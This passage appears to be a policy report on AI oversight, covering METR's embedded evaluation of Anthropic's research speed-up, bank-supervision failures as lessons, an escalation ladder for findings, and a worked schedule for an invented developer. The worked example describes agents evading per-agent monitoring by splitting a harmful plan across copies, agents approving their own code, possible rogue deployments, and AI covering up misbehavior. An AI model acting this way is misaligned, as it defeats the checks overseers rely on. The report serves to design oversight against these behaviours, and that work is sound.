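The first major result of this kind of access was METR's November 2026 assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the METR team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff. That is a little over half a year's work for one person. The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

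METR published a week after the on-site work ended, much sooner than for most of its earlier reviews of Anthropic. This may be partly because the evaluators could ask questions and get data as they went, instead of starting from a finished company report.

METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. It estimated that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or its models may be less finely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

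METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, but it was much less sure about late 2025, when other factors probably mattered more. Lorica cautions that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Given these limits, the assessment makes it likely that Anthropic needs closer attention than it did a year ago, but it doesn't show how much closer, which limits its use in setting a schedule.

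Access also let METR check Anthropic's public claim that the speed-up was below a factor of two. METR read the private version of the August report and, according to Brinsa, suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. An outsider with only the public report could not have made that correction.

The public still can't check most of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. The company said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what they hid. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently if they had been able to see it.

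Redactions had mattered far less in the spring, when METR examined the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. No redacted information was important to the conclusions of METR's report, except where noted. The difference is probably due to the subject. A company can describe a weak safeguard without helping competitors build better models, but competitors want evidence about how it speeds up research.

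The November assessment is only a partial test of the new arrangement. Anthropic announced the employee-like access two weeks before the on-site work ended, and Lorica notes that METR didn't have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this assessment, whereas in October it promised to make only narrow redactions. METR's next report will show whether the narrower terms make a difference.

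### What invited evaluators cannot do

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argued flatly that it is not. The essay appeared in September, before Anthropic published its terms, and criticized the comparison with bank supervisors over METR's independence, money, size and lack of power.

Some of the evidence on independence comes from METR, which has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accounting firm with similar ties would have to decline the audit. The objection is fair, and Beim's interviews suggest that closeness can weaken oversight even when everyone behaves honestly. METR's record partly answers it. METR publicly disputed the reasoning in Anthropic's February risk report, and in November it thought Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the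 company's early-warning threshold. Those disagreements don't rule out softer treatment elsewhere, so METR should also publish a conflict-of-interest check by someone outside the field, as Gyges suggests.

Gyges points out that free use of Anthropic's models is worth a great deal, and that some of METR's funding traces back to a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Bank supervision shows that money from the supervised company need not compromise the supervisor, since the OCC is funded by fees from the banks it examines. But the banks can't withhold those fees when they dislike a finding, whereas Anthropic could stop supplying free access at any time.

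The objection about size is weaker. METR had about 35 employees and Anthropic had thousands, but bank examiners are also heavily outnumbered. JPMorgan had about 259,000 employees in 2012, or roughly 4,000 for each resident OCC examiner. Six METR staff would match that ratio at a company of 24,000. The comparison makes METR's position look somewhat better than it is, because bank examiners can draw on standard accounts and on colleagues at other banks, while AI evaluators often have to invent their methods.

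The strongest objection is that the evaluators lack power. Bank examiners can't send anyone to prison, as Gyges implies, but their agencies can fine a bank, bar its executives from the industry and refer suspected crimes to prosecutors. METR can do none of this, and Anthropic can end its access. One reply is that METR can publish, which bank examiners can't. If Anthropic expelled the evaluators after a critical report, customers and investors would probably hear about it. But publicity is a poor defence against slower pressure. Anthropic could reduce access a little each month, or the evaluators might avoid a sensitive subject to be invited back.

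Anthropic says embedded evaluators make it easier to verify whether it is meeting its responsibility for safety, but do not replace that responsibility. Amodei has also proposed making embedded evaluators part of federal law. If that law stopped developers from choosing or dismissing their own reviewers, it would address most of the objection about power. Until then, an agreement could at least run for a fixed term and require the developer to tell a regulator in writing why it ended or narrowed the reviewers' access.

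A simpler criticism of OpenAI's pilots is that they don't match what Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the programme as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access in the pledge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed, but praised the choice of evaluators and pointed out that nobody had forced OpenAI to admit them. OpenAI says the pilots meet its commitments under the White House Accord, which Mowshowitz finds plausible. Transluce's plan for broader access in 2027 is some reason to treat the pilots as a first step, though its details are not final.

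### Work out when presence is worth its cost

The practical choice is whether to add an embedded team to full reviews that already happen every six months. The team pays for itself if it prevents more harm than it costs. Using the symbols from the earlier cost rule, that means

s × λ × h × (T/2 − d) > P,

where *λ* is the number of material changes a year, *h* is the yearly harm from each undetected change, and *T* is the gap between full reviews in years. The new terms are *s*, the share of changes that the team catches, *d*, the average time it takes to catch one and get it fixed, and *P*, the yearly cost of the team to everyone involved. Without the team, a change waits T/2 on average.

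Suppose that a team of six costs $6 million a year, that *h* is $20 million as before, and that the team gets a problem fixed within two weeks. The team then saves about $4.2 million for each change it catches. The table shows the harm the team would prevent each year.

| Material changes per year | Team catches 30% | Team catches 60% | Team catches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.3m | $2.5m | $3.8m |
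| 4 | $5.1m | $10.2m | $15.2m |
| 8 | $10.2m | $20.3m | $30.5m |

At a company with one material change a year, even an excellent embedded team costs more than it saves. With four changes a year, the team must catch at least 35% of them to be worth its cost. A team that caught 60% at first but grew deferential and fell to 30% would no longer meet that threshold, although it would look just as busy. Different people should therefore carry out the full reviews, so that they can count what the embedded team missed.

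Delay can also remove the benefit of an embedded team. If arguments over access or redactions hold up a fix for three months, the problem lasts as long as it would have if left until the next full review. The team therefore needs to be able to report directly to someone who can act, such as a regulator or an independent board committee, without waiting for a public report.

The dollar figures are invented, so the inequality is most useful for comparing developers. It should include only problems that cheaper methods would miss. Randomly checking logs for five developers takes about half of one person's working year, so a problem that shows up clearly in the logs does not justify paying for a permanent team.

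Of the three invented developers described earlier, Alder is the clearest case for permanent reviewers, because its agents' research brings frequent changes that outsiders can't see. Brook changes slowly, so the security reviews already planned for it are enough. Corrin could host a team of reviewers for each large training run, from the start of training until a month after internal use begins, and have none between runs.

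## Make sure a warning leads to action

Oversight can fail because nobody looks in time, because reviewers miss the problem, or because they see it and nobody acts. More frequent reviews help with problems caught too late, and better data and more skilled reviewers help with missed problems. Neither helps when a supervisor knows about a problem and doesn't act on it, which happened repeatedly before the 2008 financial crisis.

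| Case | Nobody looked in time | Somebody looked and missed it | Somebody saw it and nothing followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Rock, 2007 | Main failure: three years allowed between full reviews | The 2006 review included no serious financial analysis | Staff did not pursue the risks that the review had raised |
| Washington Mutual, 2008 | No, examiners came every year | Only in part | Main failure: 545 findings and no formal order about its lending |
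| Other large US firms, 2005–08 | No, regulators were in constant contact | Examiners accepted managers' accounts of some risks | Main failure: examiners recorded weak risk management but did not press |
| Silicon Valley Bank, 2023 | Partly, because new supervisors took 18 months to issue ratings | Supervisors underestimated its weaknesses | 31 findings were still open when it failed |

### Northern Rock and the three-year gap

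Northern Rock was Britain's fifth-largest mortgage lender. Scoop's *Cablegate*, a copy of a US embassy cable, describes how the bank paid for rapid growth with short-term loans from other banks instead of customers' deposits. Those loans became unavailable in August 2007, and in mid-September the bank's customers queued to withdraw their savings. The Treasury Committee's *Fifth Report* (2008) called this the first run on a British retail bank since Victorian times.

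The Financial Services Authority (FSA), which supervised the bank, asked its internal auditors to find out what had gone wrong. They studied the period from January 2005 to 9 August 2007, and the FSA published a summary of their report in March 2008.

The FSA had last carried out a full review in February 2006. The supervisory team proposed another after two years, but managers chose three, according to *FSA's many failings* (Pollock, 2008). Hector Sants, the FSA's chief executive, later told members of Parliament that this gap was "inadequate" (*FSA bosses grilled over Northern Rock*, Accountancy Age).

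The team's own proposal of a two-year gap would have failed too, because it put the next review in February 2008, five months after the run on the bank. A yearly review would have taken place in February 2007, about six months before the bank's funding dried up. The auditors recommended yearly reviews for all firms whose failure would do serious damage.

Supervisors were supposed to keep in touch with the bank between full reviews. *The blame game* (Moore, 2008) reports that they held eight meetings for this purpose, with none in 2005, one in 2006 and seven in 2007. Five of the eight were on a single day, and two were phone calls. The five largest retail banks averaged 43 meetings each, apparently in 2007 alone. For the group of meetings in April 2007, the auditors found five agendas but a typed record of only part of one meeting.

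Staff changes made things worse. Until June 2006, a department that mainly supervised insurers was responsible for Northern Rock. The bank then moved to a team whose only other firm was an insurance group, and it was not supervised alongside other banks until February 2007. Three successive heads of department were responsible for it, and The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA* notes that none of them met its senior managers. But the manager and lead associate below them stayed the same, so turnover explains only part of the neglect. The department that oversaw big banks had also lost 20 staff in four years while its workload grew.

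The February 2006 review also missed the main danger. FSA rules didn't require the supervisory team to give the review panel any detailed financial analysis, so the panel had no comparison showing how much more Northern Rock relied on borrowed money than its competitors. The bank took more risks in 2006 and 2007, but the team entered none of them in the FSA's database, where senior staff might have noticed them. The FSA also had no trigger for reconsidering the three-year gap between reviews.

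The Financial Services Authority (FSA) said that even acceptable supervision might not have changed the outcome, and that Northern Rock was an extreme case among the firms its auditors compared. The Treasury Committee mainly blamed the bank's directors but also found that the FSA had "systematically failed in its regulatory duty".

The National Audit Office's *The nationalisation of Northern Rock* found that in 2004 the Treasury, the Bank of England and the FSA had identified gaps in their ability to handle a failing bank. They did some work on those gaps but didn't treat it as a priority. When the run on Northern Rock came three years later, they had to improvise.

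### Washington Mutual and its 545 findings

The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) was the main regulator of Washington Mutual, a US savings bank with more than $300 billion in assets. It examined the bank every year and began continuous supervision in 2007. *Evaluation of Federal Regulatory Oversight of Washington Mutual Bank* (2010), by the Treasury and FDIC Offices of Inspector General, counted the examiners' hours and findings. The most serious findings were called "criticisms", and the bank had to answer them in writing.

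| Examination | Hours | All findings | Criticisms | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 17,825 | 148 | 25 | 2 |
| 2004 | 22,838 | 116 | 11 | 2 |
| 2005 | 29,545 | 64 | 11 | 2 |
| 2006 | 30,784 | 45 | 3 | 2 |
| 2007 | 31,521 | 68 | 1 | 2 |
| 2008 | 31,273 | 104 | 16 | 3, then 4 |

The examiners identified the weaknesses that later caused the bank to fail. In 2003 they noted that the bank's own quality checks had found errors in 29% of the home loans it got through brokers and other lenders, against a limit of 8%. In 2005 they worried that a strong market was hiding the risk in its loans. In 2007 they pointed out that 14 employees were overseeing more than 34,000 brokers. From 2005 to 2007, while OTS kept repeating its findings, the bank made almost $618 billion of home loans.

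OTS nevertheless rated the bank 2, or "fundamentally sound", from 2001 until February 2008. It then lowered the rating to 3, and to 4 on 18 September, a week before it closed the bank. The examiners told the inspectors general that it would have been difficult to lower the rating for loan quality earlier because the bank was making money and borrowers were still paying. Under OTS's own guidance, those reasons were not enough. Reviewers of AI developers will hear a similar argument whenever a weak safeguard has not yet led to an incident.

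Between the 2003 and 2007 examinations, examination hours rose by 77% while criticisms fell from 25 to one. Some of the fall may reflect real progress, since OTS thought the bank's ordinary lending had improved. But criticisms jumped to 16 once the losses began, which suggests that examiners had classed serious problems too leniently during the boom.

OTS also relied largely on the bank's own database to track whether the bank had fixed each problem. The inspectors general reviewed eight status reports from that database and found that examiners had signed only three. They then asked OTS about 39 criticisms that seemed to be open. Sixteen dated from 2008 and remained unresolved when the bank failed. OTS could show that another 16 had been dealt with, although for half of them the proof was handwritten notes. For the other seven, OTS either had no evidence or had replaced the criticism with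 a new one on the same subject.

The bank gained more time by making promises and changing managers. When OTS found serious problems in a business line, the bank would often replace the manager and ask OTS to give the new one a chance. OTS policy called for formal action against a bank that broke earlier commitments, but OTS used only two informal measures over this bank's lending, both in 2008.

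The first was a resolution by the bank's board in March. The bank's own regulatory relations officer drafted it. Two OTS regional officials objected that it didn't require any specific corrections, but their director approved it. The second was a memorandum of understanding, which did set dates for correcting the problems found. OTS told the bank about it in June and sent a draft on 1 August. At the bank's request, OTS removed an outside review of the board's oversight from the memorandum. OTS signed it on 7 September, 18 days before the bank closed.

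A second regulator, the FDIC, insured the bank's deposits and saw risk rising from late 2004, but could do little about it. To examine the bank on site, it needed OTS's permission and had to show that the risk was high, which it could not do without access. When the FDIC pressed for a lower rating in 2008, OTS resisted until the bank's final week. An AI regulator that shares its role with another body should therefore be able to look for danger without first having to prove that it exists.

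The Treasury and FDIC Offices of Inspector General concede that nobody can know whether earlier action would have saved the bank. The housing market was collapsing, and depositors withdrew a net $16.7 billion in the bank's last eight days. But OTS could have acted in 2006 or 2007, when the bank was still making many of the loans that later went bad.

### The same pattern at other large firms

The problem extended beyond Washington Mutual. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed examination records from a small number of large financial firms. The office reported in *Financial Regulation* (Williams, 2009), its March 2009 testimony to a Senate subcommittee, that regulators had identified many weaknesses in how the firms managed risk but took no forceful action until the crisis began.

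At one firm, a 2005 examination concluded that the board and senior managers had failed to oversee financial reporting, internal audit and the amount of risk the firm took. Later examinations found some of the same weaknesses. The examiners did not take stronger action because the firm seemed to have enough capital and its managers had presented plans for improvement.

At another firm, examiners reported in 2006 that staff had not properly tested the models they used to measure credit risk. The regulator demanded corrections but let the firm keep using the models. Some of the weaknesses remained in late 2007, and the regulator didn't close the matter until late 2008. Another firm faced 64 open demands from its regulator about risk management and internal controls, and had dealt with only a few by January 2009. Some of that work, such as replacing computer systems, was bound to be slow. Another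 regulator didn't track whether firms had made the changes it had asked for.

Examiners also missed some risks. One team largely accepted managers' view that subprime mortgages posed little risk, a view based partly on the lack of past losses. In 2006 the Federal Reserve found that none of the large banks it reviewed had tested for a crisis severe enough to bankrupt the bank. Officials admitted they had not imagined a crisis as bad as the one that came, and said banks would probably have resisted such tests.

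The testimony can't show how common these failures were, because the auditors chose only a few firms and could not name the banks. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created to investigate the crisis, concluded more broadly in January 2011 that regulators had ample power in many areas and chose not to use it. Six of its ten members endorsed its report, while the other four dissented and gave different explanations of the crisis.

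### Silicon Valley Bank fifteen years later

The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 shows how much of the lesson supervisors had learned. Its parent company's assets roughly tripled between 2019 and 2021, to more than $200 billion. In February 2021 this growth moved the company from the Federal Reserve's group for regional banks to the stricter group for large banks.

The new team issued its first ratings in August 2022, 18 months after the move. It judged the company's governance and controls deficient and began preparing a memorandum of understanding, but had not delivered it when the bank failed seven months later. By then the bank had 31 open findings, about three times as many as similar banks had.

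The Federal Reserve Board (2023) concluded from its own review that supervisors did not fully appreciate the bank's weaknesses as it grew, and did too little to make the bank fix the ones they found. The bank's failure cost the deposit insurance fund an estimated $16.1 billion, according to beSpacific.

Investigators disagreed about the cause of the delay. The Federal Reserve's review partly blamed lighter rules for mid-sized banks and a less assertive culture among supervisors. *Silicon Valley Bank failure*, an analysis by the law firm Davis Polk, notes that the Federal Reserve's inspector general was more critical of the supervisory staff. The inspector general did not blame the change in culture, and blamed the lighter rules only for the period when the bank had $50 billion to $100 billion in assets.

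Both Northern Rock and Silicon Valley Bank changed supervisors while they were growing fast. When an AI developer moves into a stricter tier, it should get a full review within about three months. The old team should also hand over every open finding with its original deadline. Otherwise a developer such as Corrin, the fast-growing company in the earlier example, could get less attention just when the regulator has decided it needs more.

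### Most bank supervisors act, but late

These cases are well known because supervision went badly, so they are a poor guide to how it usually works. Correia and colleagues studied confidential records of more than 200,000 US bank examinations from 2000 to 2023, a period in which about 550 banks failed.

| | All banks | Within five years of failure | Within one year of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
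| Average rating | 1.8 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Rated 1 or 2 | 89% | 52% | 7% |
| Rated 4 or 5 | 3% | 37% | 87% |
| Average gap between examinations | 415 days | 256 days | 177 days |
| Average length of an examination | 31 days | 44 days | 51 days |

By the last year before failure, supervisors had recognised most of the failing banks and were examining them more than twice as often as other banks. Federal agencies had taken public enforcement action against at least 80% of the banks that failed, compared with about 35% of those that survived. Washington Mutual was therefore unusual in keeping a rating of 2 until seven months before it failed.

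The supervisors were worse at predicting failures years ahead, though. About half of the ratings in the five years before failure were still 1 or 2, and over longer periods simple financial measures predicted failure better than the ratings did. The ratings were also accurate in the last year partly because supervisors decide when to close a bank. Of 557 failures since 2000, all but 28 happened on a Friday, the day the FDIC prefers for closing banks.

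Correia and colleagues tested whether strictness makes a difference by again using the banks that alternate between state examiners and the stricter federal ones. This rotation, rather than a bank's condition, partly determined whether the bank had a federal examination in the 18 months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008.

Stricter supervision raised a bank's chance of failing during the crisis by 3.2 percentage points, when the overall failure rate was 3.4%. Many of the banks that failed under it were probably insolvent already. Supervisors closed them about a year sooner, and their failures cost the insurance fund around 9% less relative to their assets, though part of that saving may have come from closing banks that were in better shape. Banks under stricter supervision also paid out less in dividends.

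Strictness also led these banks to cut every kind of lending, including business loans with relatively low default rates, and to reduce their staff and branches. An AI regulator would face a similar trade-off, because restricting a model also stops people from using it for good purposes.

The two sets of evidence are consistent once we account for size and time. The experiment covered only state-chartered banks with less than $10 billion in assets, and Washington Mutual had more than 30 times that amount. Washington Mutual also provided up to 15% of OTS's fee income, so OTS had reasons to avoid confronting it that would not have applied to a small bank. Frontier AI developers are few and powerful, so in this respect they are more like Washington Mutual than the banks in the experiment.

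The typical failing bank also declined over about five years, so a supervisor who acted in the last year could still limit the losses. An AI developer might have no such decline. A profitable company whose previous model caused no trouble can still produce a dangerous one, so waiting for overwhelming evidence is riskier than it is with banks.

### Why mandatory steps came too late

Congress had already tried to stop supervisors from waiting. After the bank failures of the 1980s, it passed a law in 1991 that requires regulators to take certain steps as a bank's capital falls, an approach called prompt corrective action. The U.S. Code sets out the capital categories.

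| Bank's capital | What follows |
|---|---|
| Meets or exceeds the minimum | The bank can't pay a dividend that would take it below the minimum |
| Undercapitalised | The bank must submit a recovery plan, generally within 45 days, and the agency generally has 60 days to decide on it. Until the agency accepts a plan, the bank can't grow and generally can't open branches or start new kinds of business |
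| Significantly undercapitalised | The agency must take at least one stronger step, such as making the bank sell shares, merge or dismiss executives |
| Critically undercapitalised | The agency normally puts the bank under outside control within 90 days |

Two features are worth copying. First, the limits on growth take effect automatically. Second, if an undercapitalised bank fails to submit or carry out an acceptable plan, regulators treat it as significantly undercapitalised, so stalling makes its position worse.

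The weakness of prompt corrective action is that it relies on a bank's reported capital, which falls only after the bank records its losses. A failing bank has a strong incentive to delay doing so. Correia and colleagues found that capital at failing banks fell by about 9 percentage points of assets in the five years before they failed, and that about 4 of those points came from corrections to reports the banks had already filed. Many banks became critically undercapitalised only just before they failed. As a result, only about a quarter of failing banks were ever subject to prompt corrective action. Washington Mutual and Silicon Valley Bank never were, because both counted as well capitalised until the day they closed.

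The timetable would also be slow for AI. The 45 days for a plan and 60 days for a decision add up to 105 days. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they would nearly double before the company and the regulator agreed on what to do.

### An escalation ladder for AI findings

Because AI has no agreed measure comparable to bank capital, an escalation rule for developers should depend on how long a finding has gone unresolved. Everyone can count the days without agreeing on how dangerous the model is, and the count starts before any harm occurs.

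The draft below applies only to serious findings, since not every finding needs this treatment. At Washington Mutual, only 67 of 545 findings (12%) were criticisms. For AI, a finding should count as serious if the problem could contribute to grave harm or makes the last review's conclusion unreliable.

| Latest day | Who must act | What they must do | If they do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Lead reviewer | Send the finding to a named executive, the developer's board and the regulator | The review counts as unfinished |
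| 7 | Named executive | Accept the finding and give a repair date, or dispute it with evidence | The finding stands as written |
| 30 | Named executive | Finish the repair and let the reviewer test it | The developer can't expand the affected use, and the board takes over |
| 40 | Board's safety committee | Order a repair, a restriction or a stop, with written reasons | The regulator takes over at once |
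| 60 | Regulator | Confirm the repair, issue a binding order, or allow one 30-day extension and publish the reasons | The affected use stops until a reviewer confirms the repair |
| 90 | Regulator | Fine a developer that has ignored an order, or withdraw the model | The regulator must explain the delay to the legislature in public |

The time horizon would grow about one and a half times in the 60 days before the affected use stops. Sixty days is still a long time for an urgent problem, such as thieves who still have access to model weights or an agent that is attacking outside systems. In those cases the executive should have 24 hours to contain the problem and the regulator 72 hours to decide, with a temporary stop if either misses its deadline.

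The "affected use" should be as narrow as the problem allows. If reviewers find that a developer's monitoring misses some actions by its coding agents, the default should restrict those agents but not the public chatbot. This limits the harm from being strict, which in the banking study was lost credit.

Several rules would prevent the delays that Washington Mutual obtained:

- The reviewer keeps the list of open findings, and only the reviewer can close one.
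- A plan, a promise or a new manager does not restart the clock.
- A finding that comes back goes straight to the regulator.
- The developer can comment on an order but can't draft it.
- No developer can get a satisfactory overall conclusion while a serious finding is overdue.

In its 2004 examination, OTS asked Washington Mutual's board to deal with weak checks on home loans, and it found the same problem again in 2005. Under the rule on repeated findings, the problem would have reached the binding-order stage by late August 2005, more than two and a half years before the board's resolution of March 2008.

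Automatic steps can also do damage, because some findings will be wrong. Suppose that restricting a use costs $3 million a week, and that leaving a real flaw in place does $20 million of harm a week. If *p* is the chance that the finding is right, a restriction is worth its cost when

20p > 3, so p > 15%.

If the finding has an even chance of being right, waiting eight weeks for certainty has an expected cost of $80 million, compared with $24 million for the restriction. These figures are invented, and a regulator would seldom know the real ones well. But they show why it can make sense to restrict a use before anyone has proved the danger, especially if the harm can't be undone. If a developer disputes a finding, outside experts should rule on it within 14 days, while the restriction stays in place.

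A harder problem is that reviewers might avoid calling a finding serious, because doing so triggers a deadline and a dispute with the company. Reviewers who work inside a developer would be under the most pressure, and may come to defer to it. After Northern Rock failed, the FSA set up a group of specialists to check how its own supervisors handled every major firm. An AI regulator could similarly have people outside the review team re-grade a random sample of findings every six months. A year like 2007 at Washington Mutual, with 68 findings and only one criticism, should prompt a closer look.

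### Who could enforce the ladder today

No existing body could enforce the whole ladder, and no law imposes its deadlines. The EU's AI Office comes closest.

| Step | Who can compel it today | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Send the finding to a regulator | The AI Office can demand documents | Evaluators who work by invitation have no general duty to report to a regulator |
| Reply with a repair date | The AI Office, through its compliance talks | A fixed deadline |
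| Repair the problem | The AI Office can require corrective measures. California can seek penalties if a large developer breaks its own safety framework | A US power to order repairs when the framework itself is weak |
| Restrict or stop a use | The AI Office, in serious cases. At OpenAI, the Foundation's safety committee can halt a release | A clear power over models that a US developer uses only internally |
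| Fine the developer | The AI Office and state attorneys general | US fines large enough to matter |

California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which Alder, the invented developer with yearly revenue of $40 billion, earns in about 13 minutes. The EU's maximum of 3% of turnover would cost Alder $1.2 billion. But the AI Office has no deadline for moving from talks to an order. OTS also had strong formal powers over Washington Mutual's lending and never used them.

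The state laws mainly punish developers for breaking their own frameworks, failing to publish or report what they should, or making false statements. If a reviewer finds that a company followed its framework but the framework is too weak, a state attorney general would have little to enforce. The UK and US government institutes that test models by agreement can't order developers to fix problems either.

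Developers are under pressure to act on findings by METR and other invited evaluators mainly when those findings are made public. For example, no law set a deadline for settling METR's disagreement with Anthropic over whether the July models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. OpenAI will face even less pressure to act on Transluce's unpublished findings about its internal-only models. The Foundation's safety committee will see those findings and can stop a release, but a model already in internal use may never be released.

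Publicity is still a more useful tool with AI developers than with banks. Regulators keep bank ratings secret partly because bad news can start a run and destroy a bank that might have recovered. An AI developer has no depositors, so a regulator could publish an overdue finding much sooner, as long as it left out details that would help an attacker.

Developers could adopt much of the ladder without a law. Their agreements with embedded evaluators could set the same deadlines, give the evaluators control of the list of open findings, and let them send any overdue finding to a regulator without redactions. A developer could still break such an agreement, but the regulator would then know about the problem, and the developer could no longer close a finding on its own.

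## A full schedule worked through for one developer

This example uses Alder, the strongest of the three invented developers, because it needs every part of an oversight schedule. Suppose it trains a new flagship model every four months, updates each one monthly, and uses it internally for two months before releasing it. All the numbers below are illustrative.

### The design and its cost

Alder gets a full review every January and July and a targeted review every April and October. Six evaluators work inside the company all year and also carry out the random record checks.

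The overseers should expect about five triggered reviews a year. If Alder makes five material changes a year and the signals are as accurate as in the earlier example, the signals will give four real alarms and 0.7 false ones, and miss one change.

| Part | Number per year | Person-weeks each | Person-weeks per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | 2 | 48 (16 people for 3 weeks) | 96 |
| Targeted review | 2 | 9 (3 people for 3 weeks) | 18 |
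| Triggered review | 5 | 6 (2 people for 3 weeks) | 30 |
| Embedded evaluator, including record checks | 6 | 46 | 276 |
| Total | | | 420 |

At 46 working weeks a year, 420 person-weeks is about nine full-time people. If each costs $1 million a year, as in the earlier example of an embedded team, the schedule costs about $9.1 million, which Alder earns in two hours.

The estimate for triggered reviews has the best support. When METR tested OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents, two people found several new weaknesses in three weeks, according to METR's *Updates* page.

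The estimate for full reviews is the least reliable, because nobody has done one yet. METR's assessment of Anthropic's research pace took about 27 person-weeks and covered only one subject. Reviewing all of Alder in 48 person-weeks is plausible only if the embedded team has already gathered much of the evidence. If a full review took twice as many, the schedule would need about 11 people.

Six embedded evaluators is realistic, because METR has six people at Anthropic and Apollo Research is sending six to OpenAI. At Alder, two could follow training, two internal deployment, and one security. The sixth would have no fixed post and could examine whatever the others don't cover.

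If each evaluator leaves after two years, training newcomers takes up an eighth of the team's time, so the 276 person-weeks provide only about 240 weeks of effective work.

### One year, month by month

| Month | What happens at Alder | What the overseers do |
|---|---|---|
| January | Routine update | Full review, using evidence as of 1 January; they publish it on 31 January |
| February | Internal use of flagship A begins | Triggered review; no serious findings |
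| March | Test scores jump after an update | Triggered review; a false alarm |
| April | Alder releases A | Targeted review of security; they find an old access key that still works |
| May | An update changes how agents work together | Nothing, because no signal fires |
| June | Internal use of flagship B begins | Triggered review; Alder disputes the main finding |
| July | Routine update | Full review; they discover the May change |
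| August | Alder releases B | Random record check; they find that one team has switched off monitoring |
| September | Agents start approving their own code | Triggered review, after an embedded evaluator hears about it |
| October | Internal use of flagship C begins | Triggered review, and a targeted review of monitoring |
| November | Routine update | Random record check; they find nothing |
| December | Alder releases C | They recalculate the intervals for next year |

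The false alarm in March starts when the updated model's scores jump on two tests at once. Two reviewers investigate and find that questions from both tests had leaked into the training data, so the model has learned the answers without becoming more capable. Because both tests had the same fault, the two jumps were not independent evidence. The alarm takes up six person-weeks, or 1.4% of the year's work, and the reviewers replace the leaked questions.

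The May update is more serious. It makes Alder's agents better at dividing a long job among several copies of the model. Alder's monitoring system reads one agent's activity at a time, so it would miss a harmful plan divided among agents if each step looked harmless. The update doesn't trigger any signal because it involves little training, gives the agents no new permissions and barely affects tests of a single agent. The embedded team's record check in June also misses the problem, because the team reads the logs one agent at a time.

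The full reviewers find it on 10 July, when they read all the logs from a few randomly chosen days together. It has gone unseen for 67 days. They find it because they are different people using a different method.

The danger in this example is realistic. After its spring study of four developers, METR concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge.

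On 22 June, reviewers report that flagship B may have crossed a threshold in Alder's safety framework, which requires tighter controls once AI doubles the speed of research. On 29 June, Alder disputes this and estimates a speedup of 1.7 times. While outside experts consider the evidence, the regulator requires a person to approve every change that agents make to training code.

On 13 July the experts uphold the finding. They think 1.7 is a reasonable central estimate, but the evidence is consistent with anything from 1.3 to 2.4, so Alder can't show that it is below the threshold. Alder has the tighter controls working by 22 July, the 30-day deadline on the escalation ladder. If the experts had rejected the finding, the restriction would have slowed Alder's research for two weeks without good reason.

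When METR and Anthropic actually disagreed over the July models, no outside panel had to decide by a fixed date, and no rule restricted use of the models in the meantime.

### How long each problem stays unseen

The table includes two smaller lapses. A contractor left Alder on 27 February, but the contractor's access key kept working. On 22 July, the day after reviewers finished the on-site work for the full review, one team switched off monitoring to make its agents run faster. The last column assumes that the next full review would have found each problem on the review's tenth day. For the May change, it also assumes no full review in July.

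| Problem | What found it | Days unseen | Days unseen without that part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old access key | Targeted review | 46 | 133 |
| Agents that avoid monitoring by dividing a job | Full review | 67 | 251 |
| Flagship B may have crossed a threshold | Triggered review | 21 | 39 |
| Monitoring switched off | Random record check | 28 | 172 |
| Agents approving their own code | Embedded evaluator | 3 | 118 |

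In September, Alder's managers called the new approval system a "trial", so nobody filed the request that would have triggered a review. An embedded evaluator heard about the system in a team meeting three days later. An outsider reading the company's documents could have missed it for months.

The triggered review saved the least time because a full review was due soon anyway. If internal use of flagship B had begun in August, the wait for the next full review would have been more than five months. The value of a trigger therefore depends partly on when in the review schedule it happens to occur.

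The record checks depend on reliable logs. In October 2026, METR argued that companies should protect the tools that record agents' actions as carefully as other critical security systems, because AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehavior. Alder's agents should not be able to edit the logs that the evaluators read.

### Change the assumptions

The next table shows the schedule recalculated for three other cases. In the first, Alder's doubling time falls from 3.6 months to 1.8 and material changes come twice as often. In the second, Alder has no embedded team. The third is Brook, the smaller and slower-moving developer with weak security.

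| Person-weeks per year | Alder | Alder, doubling time halved | Alder, no embedded team | Brook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reviews | 96 | 222 | 96 | 48 |
| Targeted reviews | 18 | 0 | 54 | 36 |
| Triggered reviews | 30 | 48 | 30 | 18 |
| Separate record checks | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Embedded team | 276 | 276 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 420 | 546 | 185 | 107 |
| Full-time people | 9.1 | 11.9 | 4.0 | 2.3 |

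If the doubling time halves, the gap between full reviews falls from about six months to 2.6 months, with the same fourfold limit on growth and one month to publish. That makes the targeted reviews in between unnecessary. The total work rises by only 30%, but it becomes harder to organise. A team of 16 that spends three weeks on each full review can do about 15 a year. Five developers need ten full reviews a year at the current pace but 23 at the faster one, so the overseers would have to recruit a second team.

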